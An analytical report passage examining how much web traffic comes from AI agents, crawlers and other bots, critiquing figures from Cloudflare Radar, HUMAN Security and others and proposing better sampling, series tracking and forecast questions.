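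Thales describes AI agents as a third category of automated traffic, alongside good and bad bots, but doesn't count them. It divides the AI traffic it can detect into crawlers (85%) and fetchers (15%), and warns that a much larger portion of AI-driven automation remains unverified. Thales would presumably count an undeclared browsing agent as a person or as a bad bot, since 41% of the bad bots in its data claimed to be Chrome.

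Known Agents has a class for AI agents that operate a real browser, but leaves it out of its list of the most active types. The 15 listed types add up to 99.9% of bot visits, so allowing for rounding, recognised agents probably make up at most a few tenths of a percent of bot visits, or around 0.1% of all visits or less. The bot total also includes a program called "Known Agent", apparently the company's own, which made 5.5% of bot visits. Without it, the bot share would drop from 35% to about 34%.

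Packer checked his 0.2% estimate against a study by Microsoft Clarity, a free analytics service. Clarity found 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 projects (a project is usually one website), or about 23 each. It didn't publish the total number of sessions, so Packer tried plausible values. Agents made up about 0.05% of sessions if the average project had 50,000, and about 0.23% if it had 10,000. The current share could be higher, because Clarity recognised only the agents of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and its data ended in early September, before Meta's Muse became prominent. But if Microsoft chose projects where it had already found agents, the share across all of Clarity's sites would be lower.

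### HUMAN Security's missing denominator

HUMAN Security's chief executive, Stu Solomon, seems to contradict the company's benchmark report in an interview he gave when it was published. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) reports him as saying that "about 2%" of the online traffic the company observed came from agentic behaviour, whereas the report's 1.7% is a share of AI-driven traffic only.

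The two figures can't both be right for the same month. If agents were 1.7% of AI-driven traffic and 2% of all traffic, AI-driven traffic would be 2 ÷ 1.7, or 118%, of all traffic. Solomon also said that machines generate about half of the traffic the company sees. Even if all of that machine traffic were AI-driven, agents would make up about 1.7% of 50%, or 0.85%, of all traffic. The most likely explanation is that "about 2%" is the 1.7% rounded up and mistakenly given as a share of all traffic instead of AI-driven traffic.

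A realistic figure is lower still, because most bots have nothing to do with AI. If AI-driven traffic were 5% to 10% of all traffic, agents would account for 0.09% to 0.17% of all traffic. The 5% to 10% range is reasonable, judging by other networks. AI bots other than Googlebot made 4.2% of HTML requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025. Known Agents classes 28% of its bot traffic as AI-related, which is 9.8% of all traffic when bots make up 35%.

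HUMAN Security hasn't published AI-driven traffic as a share of all traffic on the same websites, which would settle the matter. Neither the benchmark report nor the company's own summary (Edwards 2026, *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet*) gives this figure. The monthly editions for July and August 2026 break agent traffic down by product, industry and type of page, but they don't give a total either.

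HUMAN Security's *Examining AI Agent Traffic* (Edwards, 2025) reported nearly 4.5 million agent requests in August 2025, when the company was checking more than 20 trillion interactions a week. Scaled to the same month, that is about one agent request per 20 million interactions. This ratio is too small to be a meaningful estimate of agents' share of web traffic, and "interactions" presumably include advertising bid requests and other events that aren't website visits.

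Scraping counts offer a better comparison. HUMAN Security's study of false crawler names implies roughly a billion genuine requests from AI crawlers and fetchers in July 2025, or about 12 billion a year at that rate. The company also counted more than 150 billion attempts to scrape retail sites in 2025. Retail received 69.6% of all such attempts, so the total was about 216 billion. AI-driven traffic was therefore about 6% as large as malicious scraping. Scraping made up 18% of traffic at a typical customer, and if that share held overall, AI-driven traffic would be only about 1% of the total.

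On these numbers, agents made up between about 0.02% and 0.1% of traffic, or somewhat more in December, because AI-driven traffic grew in the second half of the year. This rough estimate assumes that one scraping attempt is one request and that both counts cover the same customers, but it is far below 2%. HUMAN Security could replace it with a measurement by publishing a single number.

### Who buys a network's services

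The networks report different companies as the largest source of AI traffic. OpenAI accounted for about 69% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN Security observed in 2025. In the 51Degrees data that Benjamin reports, AI bots made 13% of all sessions. Amazon's crawler led with 4.1% of all sessions, while OpenAI's bots made 0.09%, or 0.7% of the AI bot sessions. In a one-week sample from Thales, Meta's main crawler made 44% of AI crawler traffic. Pogorelec reports that DataDome attributed half of its AI bot traffic to Meta in the third quarter of 2026.

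The estimates use different periods and units, but these differences can hardly explain a hundredfold gap for OpenAI. Counting sessions rather than requests should, if anything, raise OpenAI's share, because its fetcher typically makes one request per visit while a crawler makes many. The networks probably cover very different websites or recognise different bots.

The customers of bot-defence companies aren't a random sample of websites. HUMAN Security has around 1,200 customers, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). Packer points out that site owners are more likely to become his customers or Cloudflare's after noticing a bot problem. Effective protection also seems to be rare. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that DataDome sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular websites. Only 2.4% were fully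 protected, and 65.3% let all ten through. Some of those sites may use a bot-defence product on lenient settings, but most of the web is probably missing from these companies' data.

Selection can raise or lower agents' measured share. Shops buy bot defence because scrapers collect their prices, and people send agents to shops for much the same information, so a network with many shops will probably record a higher share of agent traffic than the average website. But protected sites also block agents, which reduces the number of requests the network records, because an agent that might have opened ten pages may leave after one refusal. HUMAN Security's customers blocked 21.9% of agent traffic in August 2026.

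The mix of industries affects estimates of total automated traffic just as much. In Thales' data, people generated 73% of traffic to gambling sites but 16% of traffic to entertainment and arts sites. At Thales' rates, a network with traffic split equally between news and education sites would have 38% automated traffic, while one split equally between travel and telecoms sites would have 64%. Thales' overall figure of 53% therefore depends partly on which industries its customers are in.

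A few large sites can dominate a network's figures. Akamai reports that AI bot requests to all its customers rose by 185 million a day in December 2025, while those to the 20 customers with the most AI bot traffic rose by 203 million. If both figures are right, requests to its other customers fell by 18 million a day. Akamai's growth factors of 1.42 for all customers and 1.25 for the top 20 can't be right as printed, because they imply that the top 20 received more AI bot requests than all customers combined. If Akamai swapped the two factors by mistake, the top 20 received about 74% of AI bot requests. Akamai also saw agent traffic decline that month, whereas HUMAN Security saw it grow strongly late in the year.

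### Reweighting

When a network has too many sites of one kind, an analyst can correct for it by giving each kind its proper weight:

agents' share of the web = sum over sectors of (sector's share of web traffic × agents' share of that sector's traffic)

Suppose agents make up 2% of traffic to retail sites and 0.2% of traffic elsewhere. A network with 60% retail traffic would report

0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 0.2% = 1.28%

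If retail accounts for only 15% of traffic on the web as a whole, the correct figure is

0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 0.2% = 0.47%

The network's figure is nearly three times too high, even though its detector made no errors.

The correction needs two sets of numbers that are hard to find. The first is the size of each sector. In the example, the result would be 0.38% if retail were 10% of web traffic and 0.65% if it were 25%. These sizes must also be in the same unit as the agents' share. Retail could easily have 15% of the web's sessions and a different share of its requests, because product pages contain many images.

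Reweighting also requires the agents' share of traffic within each sector. HUMAN Security reports that e-commerce sites received 46% of agent traffic in August 2026, but this figure doesn't show how common agents were on those sites. They were rarer there than elsewhere if e-commerce made up 60% of all traffic on the network, and more common if it made up 30%. The company would need to publish total traffic by sector before anyone could reweight its figures.

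Even with perfect weights, the estimate can still be wrong, because retailers that buy bot defence may differ from those that don't. Suppose the 2% holds for the network's own retail customers, who receive a tenth of all retail traffic, and the true share at other retailers is 0.8%. Agents' share across retail is then 0.92%, and their share of the web is 0.31%, a third less than the reweighted estimate. An analyst can't detect this error from the network's own data and has to measure some retailers outside the network.

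### Server logs and decoy sites

Academic researchers have less commercial interest in the results, but their samples are much smaller. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), from Duke University, is the most detailed study of real server logs. It covers 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites in February and March 2025. The researchers grouped the requests into about 762,000 sessions, ending each one after five minutes of inactivity. Bots that gave a known name accounted for 41.7% of the sessions but only 26.6% of the data downloaded.

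Most of that result comes from two crawlers, Apple's Applebot and a search engine's YisouSpider, which together made 31.5% of all sessions. Googlebot made 1.2% and ChatGPT-User 0.4%. Without Applebot and YisouSpider, known bots would account for 14.9% of the remaining sessions. Both crawlers' activity varied a great deal during the six-week study, so a different six weeks could have given a very different share.

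The data also undercount people, because the researchers removed logged-in users and anyone on the university's wireless network to protect privacy. This makes the bot share too high for the sites as a whole. Bots without a known name are grouped with the people, which lowers the bot share. The data end several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, so they provide almost no information about today's browsing agents.

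Kim and colleagues collected the logs mainly to find out whether bots obey robots.txt. On one busy site, they put up three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each. Bots obeyed less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely requested the file at all. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), however, cites one study that found moderate compliance among AI bots and another that found that major AI crawlers generally respect the file. Known Agents reports that bots follow the rules 98.5% of the time. These results may conflict less than they seem to, since average compliance can be high if most requests are for pages that no rule forbids.

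Compliance with robots.txt affects agents' measured share of traffic because compliant crawlers disappear from sites that exclude them. Suppose a site receives 100 AI-driven requests a day, of which 60 come from compliant crawlers, 38 from fetchers that ignore robots.txt and 2 from browsing agents, so agents make up 2% of AI-driven traffic. If the owner bans all AI bots in robots.txt, the 60 crawler requests stop and agents' share rises to 5%, although agents are as active as before.

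Sites differ widely in what they forbid. According to *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions on AI crawlers grew between April 2023 and April 2024 from almost nothing to more than 5% of the text in major training collections, and to more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained websites. Researchers have concentrated on such sites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), which studies start-ups' websites instead, notes that earlier studies covered publishers, popular domains or the sources of training data. Most of these studies examined robots.txt files, which state owners' preferences but don't record visits.

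A log study of a single site has an even narrower base. Watanabe and Nakayashiki studied a site owned by Glasp, which carried out the study and benefits from the site's traffic. Glasp hasn't released the logs, and Watanabe and Nakayashiki declined a request to report absolute sample sizes, so nobody can combine their data with another site's.

Decoy sites can't show how common agents are, because the researchers decide who visits. Wang and colleagues' site returned an error for any address not given to participants, which kept uninvited crawlers and people out of the data.

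Measurements of how an agent or fetcher behaves on each task do carry over from decoy sites to the wider web. Chen and colleagues asked their questions between September and November 2026 on two sites that allowed every crawler, and ran most tests at least three times. These tests are enough to establish how many requests each company's fetcher typically makes per question. If the companies published how many questions led to a fetch, an analyst could use these ratios to estimate how many requests websites should receive. The ratios would need regular updates, since a company can change its fetcher at any time.

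### Activity that websites can't record

Even complete logs from every website would miss some AI use of the web. The largest omission is probably the reuse of stored pages. Chen and colleagues found that services that store pages largely ignore the limits websites set on how long to keep a copy, and that websites have no way to limit how many answers a copy is used for. A publisher that charges for each fetch therefore gets one payment, whether the copy is used to answer one question or a thousand. AI search indexes work the same way on a larger scale, since one crawler visit can supply text for months of searches.

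Borysenko notes that one visit by an AI crawler can replace many visits by readers, which also changes the denominator. *terms.txt* cites a study in which people who saw an AI summary in their search results clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% for people who saw none. Suppose a site has 1,000 human visits and 5 agent visits a day, making the agents' share 0.5%. If AI answers then replace 300 of the human visits, that share rises to 0.7%, even though the number of agent visits stays the same.

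Purchases can also bypass the website. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which, according to Edwards, lets people buy a product without leaving ChatGPT. The shop receives an order, but its web server may never send a product page. Requests to the programming interfaces mentioned earlier can bypass web pages too, and may appear in a separate log that website analytics rarely include. Thales observes traffic to these interfaces but doesn't report how much of it comes from agents.

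Mobile apps pose a similar problem, because an agent operating someone's phone can order food or send messages through apps, and the app company's servers receive the same requests as when the owner taps the screen. Activity on closed platforms is also hard to measure, because the largest social networks, marketplaces and office-software companies mostly run their own infrastructure. Outside network operators can't observe activity there, and the platforms seldom publish data on it. If people use agents heavily for email and documents, agents' share of all online activity could be well above their share of the open web.

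### A better design

A credible estimate for the whole web would start with a random sample of websites. Researchers would divide a list of active domains into groups by sector, size, region and whether the site uses bot defence, then draw sites at random from each group. Each site would supply its server log and the records from a script that every sampled site runs, and the researchers would weight the groups by their share of web traffic. Including sites without bot defence is essential because it would show how much the customers of bot-defence companies differ from other sites.

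The precision of an estimate for the whole web depends much more on the number of sites sampled than on the number of visits. Suppose agents' share of visits averages 0.5% across websites, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A random sample of 36 sites, the number in the Duke study, would give a 95% margin of about ±0.33 points, however many visits each site had. A sample of 1,000 sites would reduce the margin to about ±0.06 points. This calculation treats all sites equally, but web traffic is very uneven, so an estimate weighted by traffic would need to include all the largest sites and sample only the rest.

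Household panels could help with the weights, because they can show how human visits divide among sectors. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) combined daily traffic estimates from the company Similarweb with a Comscore panel that recorded desktop browsing in a large sample of American homes. The error in such a panel would probably be several percent, far more than the agents' likely share, so subtracting its human visits from a site's total wouldn't give a reliable estimate of automated visits. Panels could measure agents more directly if members agreed to software that records when a built-in agent takes control of the browser, which websites can't observe.

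All the sites would have to use the same definitions. At a minimum, they should keep training crawlers, AI search crawlers, fetchers and browsing agents separate, count HTML requests and sessions under one published rule, and attribute a page opened in an agentic browser to the agent only if the agent was in control at the time. They should publish counts as well as percentages, so that others can choose a different denominator. Commercial networks could adopt this part immediately, without sharing their customers' names or their detection methods.

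Researchers would also send agents to the sampled websites to measure how many the detectors miss, then correct the count as described earlier. They could label these visits by using pages with unique codes, as Chen and colleagues did, or a separate address for each visitor, as Wang and colleagues did. On a live shop, the agent would have to use the ordinary pages, so the researchers would instead record the exact time and account for each visit and look for it in the log afterwards. They would need to repeat the visits on different kinds of site because a detector's error rates vary between them.

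AI companies have the best data, because a company that runs a browsing agent processes every step the agent takes. It could count tasks, websites and pages without detecting anything, then give monthly totals for the sampled sites to an independent body, which would publish only the combined totals. If the companies reported 10 million agent page loads on those sites and the detectors had found 6 million of them, the detectors' sensitivity for those agents would be 60%. Companies could also report how many answers used stored pages and how many tasks used programming interfaces, which would cover part of the activity that websites can't record.

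Companies have reasons to exaggerate their agents' popularity, or to hide it from websites that might block them, so someone would have to check their numbers. Researchers could do this partly with the seeded visits. If their accounts opened 20,000 pages through an agent in a month, the company should report 20,000 for those accounts. Auditors like those in the advertising industry could examine the rest. No single company can count the use of open-source agents such as Browser Use, which can run on anyone's computer with a choice of models, so the estimate for these would still depend on detection.

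## Tracking the share over time and forecasting it

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote on X that bot traffic had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history", and attributed this to the rapid growth of agentic traffic. According to Wheatley, Cloudflare Radar put the bot share at 57.4% at the time, and Prince called the data "a bit messy" in a second post. Checking his claim requires older figures in the same unit, and Cloudflare had published such figures six months earlier.

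### The majority of 2025

Cloudflare's review of 2025 sorted HTML requests into those from people, AI bots, Googlebot and all other bots. At the start of that year, the other bots alone made half of all requests, while people made about 43%. Automation of every kind therefore made about 57%, nearly the same share as when Prince announced the crossover 17 months later.

The gap then widened. In the first days of June 2025, non-AI bots led people by as much as 25 percentage points. Cloudflare doesn't give the human share for those days, but it must have been around a third. AI bots and Googlebot together made 5% to 17% of HTML requests, judging by their lowest and highest shares of the year, which leaves 83% to 95% for people and the other bots. A 25-point gap then puts people at 29% to 35% and automation at 65% to 71%. On these figures, the web was more automated in early June 2025 than a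 year later.

People's share of HTML requests recovered somewhat in the autumn. From 11 September, people sometimes made more requests than non-AI bots, and on 2 December they made 47% of requests while non-AI bots made 44%. AI bots and Googlebot made the rest, so automation still accounted for 53%. For 2025 as a whole, PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* puts people's share at 43.5%, so automation averaged 56.5%.

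The next table sets these figures beside the bot share of all requests, which TechnologyChecker downloaded from Radar.

| | Bots' share of HTML requests | Bots' share of all requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2025 | About 57% | – |
| Early June 2025 | 65% to 71% | 30.4% (second quarter) |
| 2 December 2025 | 53% | 29.6% (January 2026) |
| June 2026 | 57.4% | 34.8% |

The crossover probably looked new because the public chart had changed. In December 2025, Radar's chart covered requests of every type. Cloudflare added a content-type filter on 20 May 2026, two weeks before Prince's post. Anyone who remembered a bot share of about a third would then have seen a share of more than half.

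Some commentators directly compared shares of all requests with shares of HTML requests. FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025) quoted Cloudflare's figure of around 30% of all requests. Nine months later, FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compared that 30% with the new majority of HTML requests and asked whether bots would reach 90% the next year. Bots' share of all requests had risen from 29.4% in September 2025 to 34.8% in June 2026. PPC Land's *Bots now outnumber humans on the web* used HTML figures for both dates and concluded that the composition of traffic had "shifted materially", but the total automated share was only about one point above its 2025 average.

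Other observers date the crossover much earlier. Thales puts it in 2023, according to Osmonbekov, and Wheatley notes that conventional bots overtook people more than a decade ago. Rynne Whitnah of IBM called the June figure "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one".

Short-term swings also make a crossover hard to date. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) put Radar's bot share at around 56% but reported values as high as 62% in the previous week. A series that moves six points in a week could cross 50% many times before staying on one side. A monthly average would give a more meaningful date.

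### What did change

Both series rose in the first half of 2026. The bot share of HTML requests went from 53% in early December to 57.4% in June. This supports Prince's remark, reported in The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*, that the shift took place over the past few months. The bot share of all requests stayed near 30% from the second quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 33.2% in the second quarter and 35.5% in the third.

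The bot share can stay flat while both bot and human traffic grow. In 2025, Cloudflare's index of internet traffic without bots peaked at 19% above its January level. If that index follows human requests, bot requests must have grown at a similar pace for their share to stay near 30%. Publishing an index of request volumes beside the shares would show whether bot traffic is growing, human traffic is falling, or both.

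Whether agents caused the rise depends partly on what Prince meant by "agent". The Decoder reports that he said "bot", "crawler" and "agent" all mean the same thing. In that sense, his explanation is only that automated traffic grew. Wheatley took him to mean the systems that fetch pages for chatbot users, a claim that can be tested against the data.

In the four weeks to 22 June, Radar's "AI assistant" category generated 9.0% of verified-bot traffic, compared with 26.8% for search-engine crawlers, 17.7% for AI crawlers and 12.5% for search-optimisation bots. Bots made 42 requests for every 100 human ones in January 2026 and 53 in June, an increase of 11. If assistants made up the same 9.0% of all bot traffic, they made about 5 of those 53 requests. Even if assistants had made no requests in January, they would account for less than half of the increase. Browsing agents, which are much rarer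 than fetchers, would account for far less.

This is a rough test, because unverified bots may have a different mix and Radar's figures on AI fetching are inconsistent. In its breakdown by purpose, user action made up 2.6% of AI crawling over those four weeks, but one fetcher, Anthropic's Claude-User, made 11.3% of all verified-bot requests in the fourth week. Radar evidently counts different requests in the two data sets or labels them differently.

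Another error made AI crawlers seem dominant. *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026) reports that training crawlers make up 50.6% of all traffic and search bots 10.7%. Together that is 61.3%, which exceeds the 57.4% it reports for all bots. The two figures are almost certainly shares of AI crawling, since TechnologyChecker's breakdown of AI crawling has similar shares, 52.3% for training and 10.1% for search.

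### Breaks in a series

A series has a break when the method changes and the figures before and after no longer measure the same thing. TechnologyChecker found several breaks in Radar's data by downloading the figures for old months again and comparing them with the copies it had already published. Radar's data interface is public, so others can repeat the comparison, at least for the figures that Cloudflare hasn't revised again.

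#### Search crawling relabelled as training

On 1 October 2026, TechnologyChecker downloaded Cloudflare's August breakdown of AI crawling by purpose for a second time. Cloudflare had relabeled some of the requests since the first download, which raised training's share from 40.15% to 48.25% and lowered search's by the same 8.1 points, to 8.35%. The other categories had hardly changed.

The four weeks to 22 June changed differently:

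| Four weeks to 22 June 2026 | Downloaded in June | Downloaded in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 52.3% | 51.1% |
| Mixed purpose | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| Search | 10.1% | 4.9% |
| Total of the three | 96.6% | 96.6% |

The total is again constant, but here the mixed class grew. TechnologyChecker describes a single move from search to training, which doesn't fit this window, so Cloudflare probably revised the labels more than once. Training looked five times as large as search in the June version and ten times as large in the October one.

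When a change in method breaks a series, analysts sometimes use a period measured under both methods to convert the old figures to the new basis. For training, the August figures give a conversion factor of 48.25 ÷ 40.15, or 1.20. Multiplying the original 44.9% for the second quarter of 2026 by that factor gives 54%, but Cloudflare's revised figure is 49.9%. A factor from one month doesn't carry over well to others, so analysts need the whole revised history.

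Categories can also disappear. In July 2026 Cloudflare retired the "AI assistant" category and divided its traffic between AI crawlers and page previews. Anyone who adds up the categories with "AI" in their names now misses the traffic that moved to page previews.

#### The arrival of Claude-User

Anthropic's share of verified-bot requests rose from below 2.53% in May 2026 to 12.69% in June, and most of that was Claude-User. TechnologyChecker infers that Cloudflare began verifying Claude-User that month. A newly verified bot would enter the table with all its existing traffic, but a surge in traffic would also raise the share. Daily data could help distinguish the two, since verification would more likely produce a jump on a single day. The owner of a large site could also check whether requests from Anthropic's published addresses rose in June.

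If Cloudflare just relabelled the requests as verified bots, the bot share would rise only if it had previously counted them as human, because the share already includes unverified bots. The bot share of all requests rose by 2.2 points in June, the largest monthly increase between January and September, and some of that could be due to relabelling.

Anthropic's arrival also lowered every other operator's share. Google's share of verified-bot requests fell from 30.6% in May to 28.2% in June, but with Anthropic excluded from the total, it rose from about 31% to about 32%. Adding a large new member to any table of shares has the same effect.

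In the last week of July, Cloudflare began listing an agent called "Claude" (4.2% of requests) alongside Claude-User (3.3%). By September, it had dropped the Claude-User name and kept "Claude". A program that looked up only the old name would have wrongly reported that one of the web's busiest fetchers had disappeared.

#### The step of 24 September

The bot share of all requests averaged 35.2% from 1 to 23 September 2026. On 24 September it jumped from 37.6% to 39.6%, and it stayed near that level for the rest of the month. The share also rose in the three countries that TechnologyChecker examined:

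| | 1–23 September | 24–30 September | Increase in bot requests per human request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 51.78% | 54.88% | 13% |
| Germany | 50.05% | 53.13% | 13% |
| Singapore | 80.83% | 82.65% | 13% |

TechnologyChecker infers that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated, because people and bots in unrelated countries don't usually change their behaviour on the same day. The last column, calculated from the shares, supports a common cause. But all three countries host large data centres, and one company starting a new crawler in several of them at once could produce the same pattern. Mexico or India would make a better test, because bots made only 12% of requests from Mexico and 16% of those from India in June.

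About 87% of bot requests come from clients that present themselves as desktop computers, compared with 46% of human requests. If the two-point increase had come from ordinary people wrongly reclassified as bots, the desktop share of bot requests would have dropped to about 85%, but TechnologyChecker found no change in the device mix. The added requests therefore looked like other bot traffic, whether they came from a new crawler or from bots that Cloudflare had previously classified as human.

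The monthly average rose from 35.4% in August to 36.2% in September, but the whole increase came from the last week of September, beginning with the step on the 24th. The first 23 days were slightly below August. Cloudflare annotates some problems in its data, including about two hours of HTTP data on 16 July, but it had posted nothing about 24 September when TechnologyChecker checked a week later.

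#### Wikimedia's revised page views

Better detection can also turn apparent human growth into a decline. In October 2025, Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation reported that Wikipedia had received unusually high numbers of apparently human page views from around May, mostly from Brazil. The foundation improved its bot detection, reclassified the traffic for March to August, and found that much of the excess in May and June came from bots built to evade detection. After the revision, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

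Reclassifying past months kept March to August 2025 comparable with each other, but the 2024 figures presumably still use the older rules. If similar bots were counted as people in 2024, that year's human figures are too high and the real decline is smaller than 8%.

#### Keeping a usable record

An analyst tracking a series should save every download with its date, and download a few old months again each time. If the figures for those months have changed, the history has been revised. A change that affects only new data, as on 24 September, leaves the old months intact and appears only as a step in the series, so daily figures are also worth keeping.

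Simple arithmetic can reveal some errors. The desktop share of all traffic must equal the average of the human and bot desktop shares, weighted by each group's share of requests. For August 2026 that average is 60.8%, but Cloudflare Radar originally returned 61.9%. Cloudflare later changed its figure to 60.8%.

Weekly patterns in mobile use can help check whether traffic is being sorted correctly into human and bot classes. Over nine weeks in the summer of 2026, the mobile share of human traffic was 5.3 points higher at weekends than on weekdays, and it rose every weekend. The average difference for bots was 0.8 points. If a new rule moved many people into the bot class, the mobile share of that class should rise more at weekends than it did before.

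### Growth from a small base

HUMAN Security's benchmark report put the growth in agent traffic at 7,851% in a year, to about 79.5 times its original level. Osmonbekov and many others repeated the percentage. Scraper traffic grew by 597%, or about sevenfold. Agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a network handled one million AI-driven requests in December 2024 and three million a year later. If agents made 1.7% of the later requests, they made 51,000. Dividing by the growth factor of 79.5 gives about 640 agent requests a year earlier, or 0.06% of the first million. Agent requests grew far faster than the other AI-driven requests but made up only 2.5% of the two million added.

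Such growth can't continue for long. If agents started at Packer's estimate of 0.2% of visitors and multiplied by 79.5 each year while all other traffic stayed constant, they would reach 14% after one year and 93% after two.

The monthly figures for 2026 show much slower growth. An 80-fold increase in a year corresponds to about 44% a month, but HUMAN Security reported a rise of 14.8% in June and a drop of 3.8% in July. Together these make a 10.4% rise over two months, a pace that would not quite double agent traffic in a year. The company states that July was "more than 11%" above May, which doesn't match its two monthly percentages even allowing for rounding. It may have revised the figure for one of the months.

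Two months are too few to show a lasting slowdown. Some of July's drop could be seasonal, since requests from ChatGPT-User also fell between June and August 2025, when many students and office workers were on holiday. Comparing July with the previous July would remove most of that effect. The growth figures also reflect both increased use and better recognition of agents.

Growth rates also depend on the dates chosen. In its 2025 review, Cloudflare gives the growth of user-action crawling as "over 15x" in a heading and "over 21x" in the text below. It doesn't explain the difference, but a series that starts near zero can easily produce both figures, depending on which days or averages the analyst compares. A growth rate should therefore come with the starting level, the final level and the dates. For agents, "from 0.02% to 0.2% of sessions" is more informative than "900% growth".

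### Prince's forecasts

Prince has given several dates for the crossover. According to Rijo, he first gave one at the Web Summit conference in November 2025, when Cloudflare examined its data and settled on the second half of 2027. In March 2026, at the South by Southwest festival, he moved the date to the first half of 2027. Osmonbekov attributes the second-half date to March, but Rijo's order matches Prince's own post, which gives "end of 2027, then early 2027".

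In May, Prince's staff told him that automated traffic had already overtaken human traffic. Osmonbekov and Rijo both conclude that this happened more than a year earlier than predicted, and Prince agrees that all his predictions about it have been wrong.

That verdict depends on which series is used. Bots already made most HTML requests when Prince gave his first forecast, so a crossover in 2027 makes sense only for some other measure, presumably all requests. Bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, so that crossover hasn't happened yet and may come later than Prince forecast.

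Bots made 43 requests per 100 human ones in the third quarter of 2025 and 55 a year later, an increase of 28%. At that rate, bot requests would equal human requests in early 2029. Comparing only September of each year gives faster growth and moves the date to mid-2028, but that calculation includes the unexplained last week of September.

Prince now expects bots to generate a thousand times as much traffic as people in about five years, though he adds a "giant caveat" about his record. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief financial officer, Thomas Seifert, had made a similar prediction on an earnings call in August. The ratio would have to multiply by 4.5 every year to rise from 55 bot requests per 100 human requests to 100,000 per 100 in five years. At last year's growth rate of 28%, that rise would take about 31 years.

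Growth could speed up because agents may visit far more sites per task than people do. Slashdot's *Online Bot Traffic Will Exceed Human Traffic By 2027, Cloudflare CEO Says* quotes Prince's example of someone shopping for a camera, who might visit five websites where an agent would visit 5,000. If agents did most people's browsing in that way, they would visit a thousand sites for every one a person would have visited. But the figures given earlier range from one page request per question for some fetchers to about 20 searches for a research agent, far below 5,000 sites per task, so the example is better read as an upper limit than as an average.

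TechnologyChecker has made a more modest forecast that bots will pass 40% of requests during 2027. The share averaged 39.6% in the last week of September 2026, so another small change in classification could push it past 40% before 2027 begins. It is unclear from the wording whether the forecast would count as correct in that case, or whether a single day above 40% would be enough.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

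"Will bots outnumber humans online by 2027?" has no definite answer, because one could defend "yes" with HTML requests and "no" with all requests. A usable question names the series and fixes in advance how someone will read it. For example:

**Will bots make more than 50% of all HTTP requests worldwide in November 2027, according to Cloudflare Radar?**

| Term | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Series | Automated share in `radar/http/summary/bot_class` |
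| Unit and filter | Requests of every content type, from all countries, with no other filter |
| Window | 1 to 30 November 2027, in Coordinated Universal Time |
| Threshold | Above 50.00%; exactly 50.00% resolves as "no" |
| Reading date | 15 December 2027; later revisions don't count |
| Archive | Two people save and publish the full response, with the query and the time |
| Revised history | The question is void if the figure for November 2026 has moved by more than one point since the question opened |
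| Missing series | The question is void if Radar no longer publishes the share |

The content-type rule is essential because adding Radar's HTML filter would probably make the answer "yes" today. A calendar month works better than Radar's rolling 7- or 28-day windows, which end at the hour of the download, so a later query can't reproduce them exactly. The two-week wait allows for late data, since Cloudflare was still updating September's figures on 1 October.

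The rule on revised history requires someone to save the November 2026 figure when the question opens. It would detect a change like the relabelling of search crawlers, but not one like the step of 24 September, which affected only new data. Voiding the question after every unexplained step would give the resolver too much discretion. It seems better to resolve the question using the published number and have forecasters allow for changes in Cloudflare's rules as well as in traffic.

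Extending the growth rates above to November 2027 gives a bot share of about 43% to 48%, depending on the starting point. "No" is therefore more likely, but a faster spread of agents or another change in classification could change the answer. Asking forecasters for probabilities at 40%, 45%, 50% and 60% would show more about what they expect than asking about a single threshold.

A similar question about browsing agents is harder to write, because no public series gives their share of all traffic every month. HUMAN Security's monthly changes could be chained into an index, with May 2026 as 100, June as 114.8 and July as 110.4. A question based on this index would need a rule for whether the company's percentages or its summary takes precedence, since the two already disagree for July. The index would also measure growth on one company's network, not agents' share of all traffic. Packer's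 estimate is a share of all visitors, which is the right kind of measure, but a question based on it could be resolved only if his company repeated the measurement with the same definitions.

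## Which measure answers which policy question

People who ask what share of web activity comes from agents usually want to know something narrower, such as how much crawlers cost a website or how often agents buy things. Agents' share of traffic answers few of these questions.

| Policy question | Best measure | Denominator | Who holds the data | Figure that would mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
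| What does automation cost websites? | Bytes, and requests the cache can't answer | All bytes; all uncached requests | Site owners, content delivery networks | Bots' share of HTML requests |
| What do publishers lose? | Human visits lost to AI answers | Visits expected without AI | Publishers, household panels | Crawl-to-refer ratio |
| Do advertisers pay for agents? | Agent impressions left after filtering | All impressions left after filtering | Verification companies | Overall invalid-traffic rate |
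| How much buying do people delegate? | Purchases by agents, and their value | All online purchases, and their value | Shops, payment companies, AI companies | Growth in agent traffic |
| Can anyone trace an agent? | Agent sessions traceable to an operator | All agent sessions, including missed ones | Content delivery networks, AI companies | Number of verified bots |
| What harm do agents do? | Incidents, and actions that change something | Agent runs with internet access; logins or checkouts | AI companies, affected websites | Agents' share of traffic |

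### Cost to websites

A website pays to send data and to build pages, so its costs depend on bytes and on the requests its cache can't serve. At Wikimedia, bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive requests. Deciding who should pay also requires a breakdown of traffic by operator, which site owners and content delivery networks can produce from their logs.

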